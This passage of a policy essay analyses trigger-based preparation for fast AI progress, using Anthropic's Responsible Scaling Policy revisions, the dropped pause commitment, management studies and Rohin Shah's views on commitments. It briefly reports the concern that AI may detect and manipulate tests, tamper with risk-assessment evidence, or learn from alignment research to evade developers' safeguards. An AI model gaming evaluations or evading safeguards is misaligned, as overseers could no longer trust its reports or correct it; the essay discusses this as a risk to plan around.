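If p is 20% and d is 70%, acting now loses 1.2 units on average and preparing gains 0.9. As early arrival becomes more likely, the group should go beyond no-regret actions to prepare costly ones, and eventually take them. Faster progress may also leave less time between the trigger and the danger, which would lower d and narrow the range in which waiting is best.

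Clark's three actions are not equally easy to hold in reserve. A company can prepare strict security before it is needed. A legislature can pass a testing law now that applies only to models above a stated level of ability. A public warning is harder to hold in reserve, because people need time to absorb it and are slow to believe someone they have never heard of.

### One trigger, step by step

Take an AI company that wants to avoid the cost of extreme security for as long as it safely can. Its plan has four parts:

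- **Trigger:** outside auditors find that the company is improving its AI at twice the earlier rate.
- **Action:** the company moves its best models to an isolated network that only a few employees can use.
- **Preparation:** it builds the network, vets the employees, rehearses the move and agrees who will give the order.
- **If the auditors notice late:** it stops training until the move is complete.

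Suppose the move takes two months with the preparation and nine without it, and giving the order takes one month. The auditors measure every three months and need another month to report, so if the rate doubles just after a measurement, the company won't find out for four months. The last two columns show whether the network is ready before the company has a model that a foreign government would go to great lengths to steal. One column assumes this happens eight months after the rate doubles, and the other assumes four.

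| | Network ready after | Danger after 8 months | Danger after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, noticed at once | 3 months | 5 months to spare | 1 month to spare |
| Prepared, noticed 4 months late | 7 months | 1 month to spare | 3 months late |
| Unprepared, noticed at once | 10 months | 2 months late | 6 months late |
| Unprepared, noticed 4 months late | 14 months | 6 months late | 10 months late |

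A trigger works only if there is enough time to notice it, decide and act before the danger arrives. In this example, preparation saves seven months and perfect monitoring saves four, so a company that can do only one should prepare. An unprepared company is too late even if it notices the trigger immediately.

Late notice makes the fourth part of the plan necessary. If the danger comes after four months, a prepared company that noticed late has to stop training for three months, the longest delay the laboratory in Hobbhahn's plan would accept. An unprepared company would have to stop for ten months, and it would be under great pressure to continue despite the risk. If it does, strict security can protect its later models, but nobody can recover a stolen copy.

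The company could gain time by setting the trigger lower, for example at one and a half times the earlier rate. That would cause more false alarms, each leading to months of needless isolation. It could also use a low trigger for cheap steps and a high one for expensive steps.

### Choosing what to watch

The trigger in the example resembles one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The planned measures include ambitious research on security, logs of all critical AI development that AI would search for threats, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic also thinks it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding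 steps.

Readers soon found that the threshold could refer to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold referred to the pace of progress.

Shah's account of chip design shows that a trigger based on productivity can go off without any acceleration in progress. Engineers once drew circuits by hand, and software now does most of that work. He guesses that they are ten times as productive as they were two decades ago, yet chips kept improving at a steady rate because each further improvement was harder to find. He makes the same point about an AI that only writes code extremely well, which he compares to a microscope because it would be a better tool for researchers but not a new source of ideas across the whole field. He would rather measure AI progress directly and watch for it to speed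 up. That avoids the false alarm, but it can detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

Even a well-defined threshold can be hard to observe. A threshold of two falls in the middle of METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, which ran from 1.3 to 3 times, though the comparison is loose because METR's baseline may not be 2018–2024. So even with the company's internal data, METR couldn't say with confidence whether such a threshold had been crossed. A plan therefore has to state whether the company must act unless it can show that it hasn't crossed the threshold, which is the more cautious rule, or may wait for proof that it has, which risks delay.

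Anthropic faced this problem under its previous rules, which required a written case about the dangers of misaligned AI once a model crossed a certain threshold for doing AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That promise in effect added a trigger that was much easier to observe, and the action it required took fairly little effort.

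### What studies of companies found

Management researchers have studied whether organisations do better to plan or to adapt when their surroundings change quickly. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) examined eight American microcomputer firms in 1984–85, a time of rapid technical change soon after IBM had entered the market. Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management and reconstructed one or two of the firm's major decisions, such as whether to form an alliance or develop a new product.

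Four firms took six weeks to four months over each decision, and the other four took six to 18 months. Across the ten decisions, the fast firms averaged 2.4 months and the slow ones 12 months. If human-level AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier example of near timelines, there is about a 25% chance that it arrives during the extra 9.6 months.

Eisenhardt found that firms that decided quickly considered more alternatives than slow ones and used at least as much information, and often more, contrary to the usual view that managers decide quickly by considering less of both. The fast firms relied on current information about their operations and competitors instead of forecasts. They also took advice from experienced counsellors and connected each decision to other decisions and to detailed plans. She concluded that fast decisions made this way led to better performance.

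That supports using triggers, which depend on current information and prepared options. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from the same eight firms Eisenhardt used to form her conclusions, which she presented as propositions for others to test. Success may also make it easier for a firm to decide quickly.

One school of management researchers, led by Igor Ansoff, favoured formal planning in both stable and unstable conditions. Another, led by Henry Mintzberg, favoured *incrementalism*, especially in unstable conditions, with strategy developing through small steps and learning. Brews and Hunt (1999), in *Learning to plan and planning to learn*, analysed the planning practices of 656 firms and concluded that good planning includes both formal planning and incrementalism, particularly in unstable environments. Formal planning was no less useful in those environments, where firms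 were better at planning and their formal plans were easier to change.

Brews and Hunt also found that formal planning was associated with better performance only after a firm had done it for at least four years. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gives an even chance that expert-level AI arrives within that time. If the result carries over, a new organisation can't count on formal planning to help before a near deadline, and one that has planned for years has an advantage others can't quickly copy. But firms that fail early never reach four years of planning, so survival could account for part of the association.

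*Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments* (Brews and Purohit, 2007), a later survey of 886 firms, found that firms plan more as their environment becomes less stable. This is better evidence of what managers choose to do than of whether the extra planning helps.

These results may apply only partly to the arrival of human-level AI. The firms' situation was similar in some ways. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988), in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, describe an industry where information is often missing or obsolete, opportunities close quickly, and a mistake can lead to "involuntary exit". A bankrupt firm can't try again, but its engineers find other jobs, its customers buy from someone else, and researchers can compare it with the firms that survived. Researchers won't have hundreds of arrivals of human-level AI to compare, and if one ends in catastrophe, there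 may be no one left to learn from it.

The findings on how groups decide probably apply to AI companies better than the findings on results do. An AI company makes many decisions about security, testing and releases before the most dangerous one, and it can learn from them. The link between fast decisions and good performance is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous decision, because a firm that decided quickly and wrongly at least found out it was wrong, and an AI company might not find out in time.

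Current information about AI may also be less trustworthy than ordinary business data such as sales figures. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It thinks that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, people should allow for the possibility that AI has tampered with much of the key evidence. A trigger that relies on such tests could therefore fail when people need it.

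### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented attempt to set triggers in advance is Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

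Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced AI. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

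Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. In a forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite said they had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. They also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not.

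The rest of the record is better:

| What Anthropic announced in advance | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards against misuse, especially for weapons (described in October 2024) | In place by February 2026, when Anthropic promised to maintain or improve them |
| Tests of its models every three months | One round finished three days late, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months |
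| A sabotage report for each frontier model clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | Published for Opus 4.6 |
| Ambitious research projects on security (February 2026) | Launched by 2 April 2026 |
| A pause if safeguards weren't ready | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

Most of this comes from Anthropic's own account, in which the company also admits several smaller lapses, such as testing a model without some basic techniques for getting its best performance. Still, it mostly kept promises that were fairly easy to keep and within its control. It dropped the most important promise, the one that could have made it lose its position in the industry.

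Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen the reason it later gave. A promise to pause if named rivals did the same would have been weaker, but it might have lasted. The promise failed partly because it lacked the right condition. Its failure also suggests that a higher chance of early arrival makes unconditional promises less reliable, because companies stand to lose more by stopping alone when they think human-level AI is close.

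Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress in public. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it. Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this statement doesn't specify any condition that would trigger one.

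Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. He says many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. If they are right, other people's plans shouldn't depend on a company stopping voluntarily. A government that expected Anthropic to pause at a certain level, and made no preparations of its own, would have lost its main safeguard when the company replaced its policy.

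OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after incidents, so at least one leading company has been willing to stop for a while. But the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was following a plan or improvising. It was following a preset trigger only if it had stated beforehand what kind of incident would lead to what kind of pause. Waiting for an incident before pausing may be good enough when the damage is limited and repairable, but it doesn't protect against a first incident that is catastrophic.

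### Written rules or people's judgement

Shah thinks companies should make few firm commitments, mainly because researchers change their minds about what is safe. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted to add AI alignment research to models' training data so that AI could help with the research. Many now want to filter it out because they worry that a model could learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had committed to including the research would now be bound to do something many researchers consider harmful.

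Shah's other reason is that commitments don't bind. In his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy existed, he pointed out that Anthropic had already softened the strong language of its first version. He thought the strong language had been a mistake and the change was an improvement. The first version of Google's framework never used the word "commit". Critics took this as a sign of weakness, but Shah considers it a more accurate description of what the company would do. Although he is defending his employer, version 3.0 soon supported his prediction.

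He is even more critical of rules written before the evidence is available. He told Wiblin that "intelligence and optimisation pressure applied against a rule will always get around the rule" unless the rule is so strict that companies won't accept it. He prefers outside auditors who have good access to a company and time to study the details. Failing that, he would like more scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, where one careful researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies' safety practices.

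Wiblin gave reasons for making commitments anyway: they can protect a company from its own later temptations, let rivals coordinate, and give the public something definite to demand. He suggested that a company could at least commit to giving qualified auditors access. Shah thought that was better but could still backfire. For instance, testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons involves dangerous information, and many outside evaluators have weaker security than Google.

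His examples are much stronger evidence against fixing an action years ahead than against fixing the point at which somebody has to make a decision. A company could promise that if its AI progress doubles in speed, its board will announce a pause within a month or publish its reasons for continuing. New research wouldn't make that promise obsolete, and outsiders could easily see whether the company had kept it. Google DeepMind already uses similar thresholds. Shah says its tests should give a warning while a model is still some margin short of being dangerous.

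Relying on judgement also has weaknesses. Shah's team only advises, and if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with it, his decision stands. A good decision can also come too late to be carried out. A model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. It can change the filters around a model much faster than the model itself. In an emergency, even executives with good judgement can choose only from what the staff have already prepared, so a company that refuses to write rules in advance needs at least as much preparation as one that follows them.

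Anthropic has moved some way towards Shah's position. In version 3.0 it says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It thinks developers should instead have to make a strong argument that their AI is safe, ideally to third parties with authority over every developer. In April 2026 it also gave the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

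A law can hold a company to a promise it would otherwise drop, because the company can't repeal the law on its own. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Laws can also bind a company's rivals, which answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But legislators are slow to correct bad rules. Anthropic revised its policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, faster than most legislatures could amend a statute once. A law written for short AI timelines therefore probably works best if it fixes the duty to test, report and decide, and lets a regulator update the thresholds.
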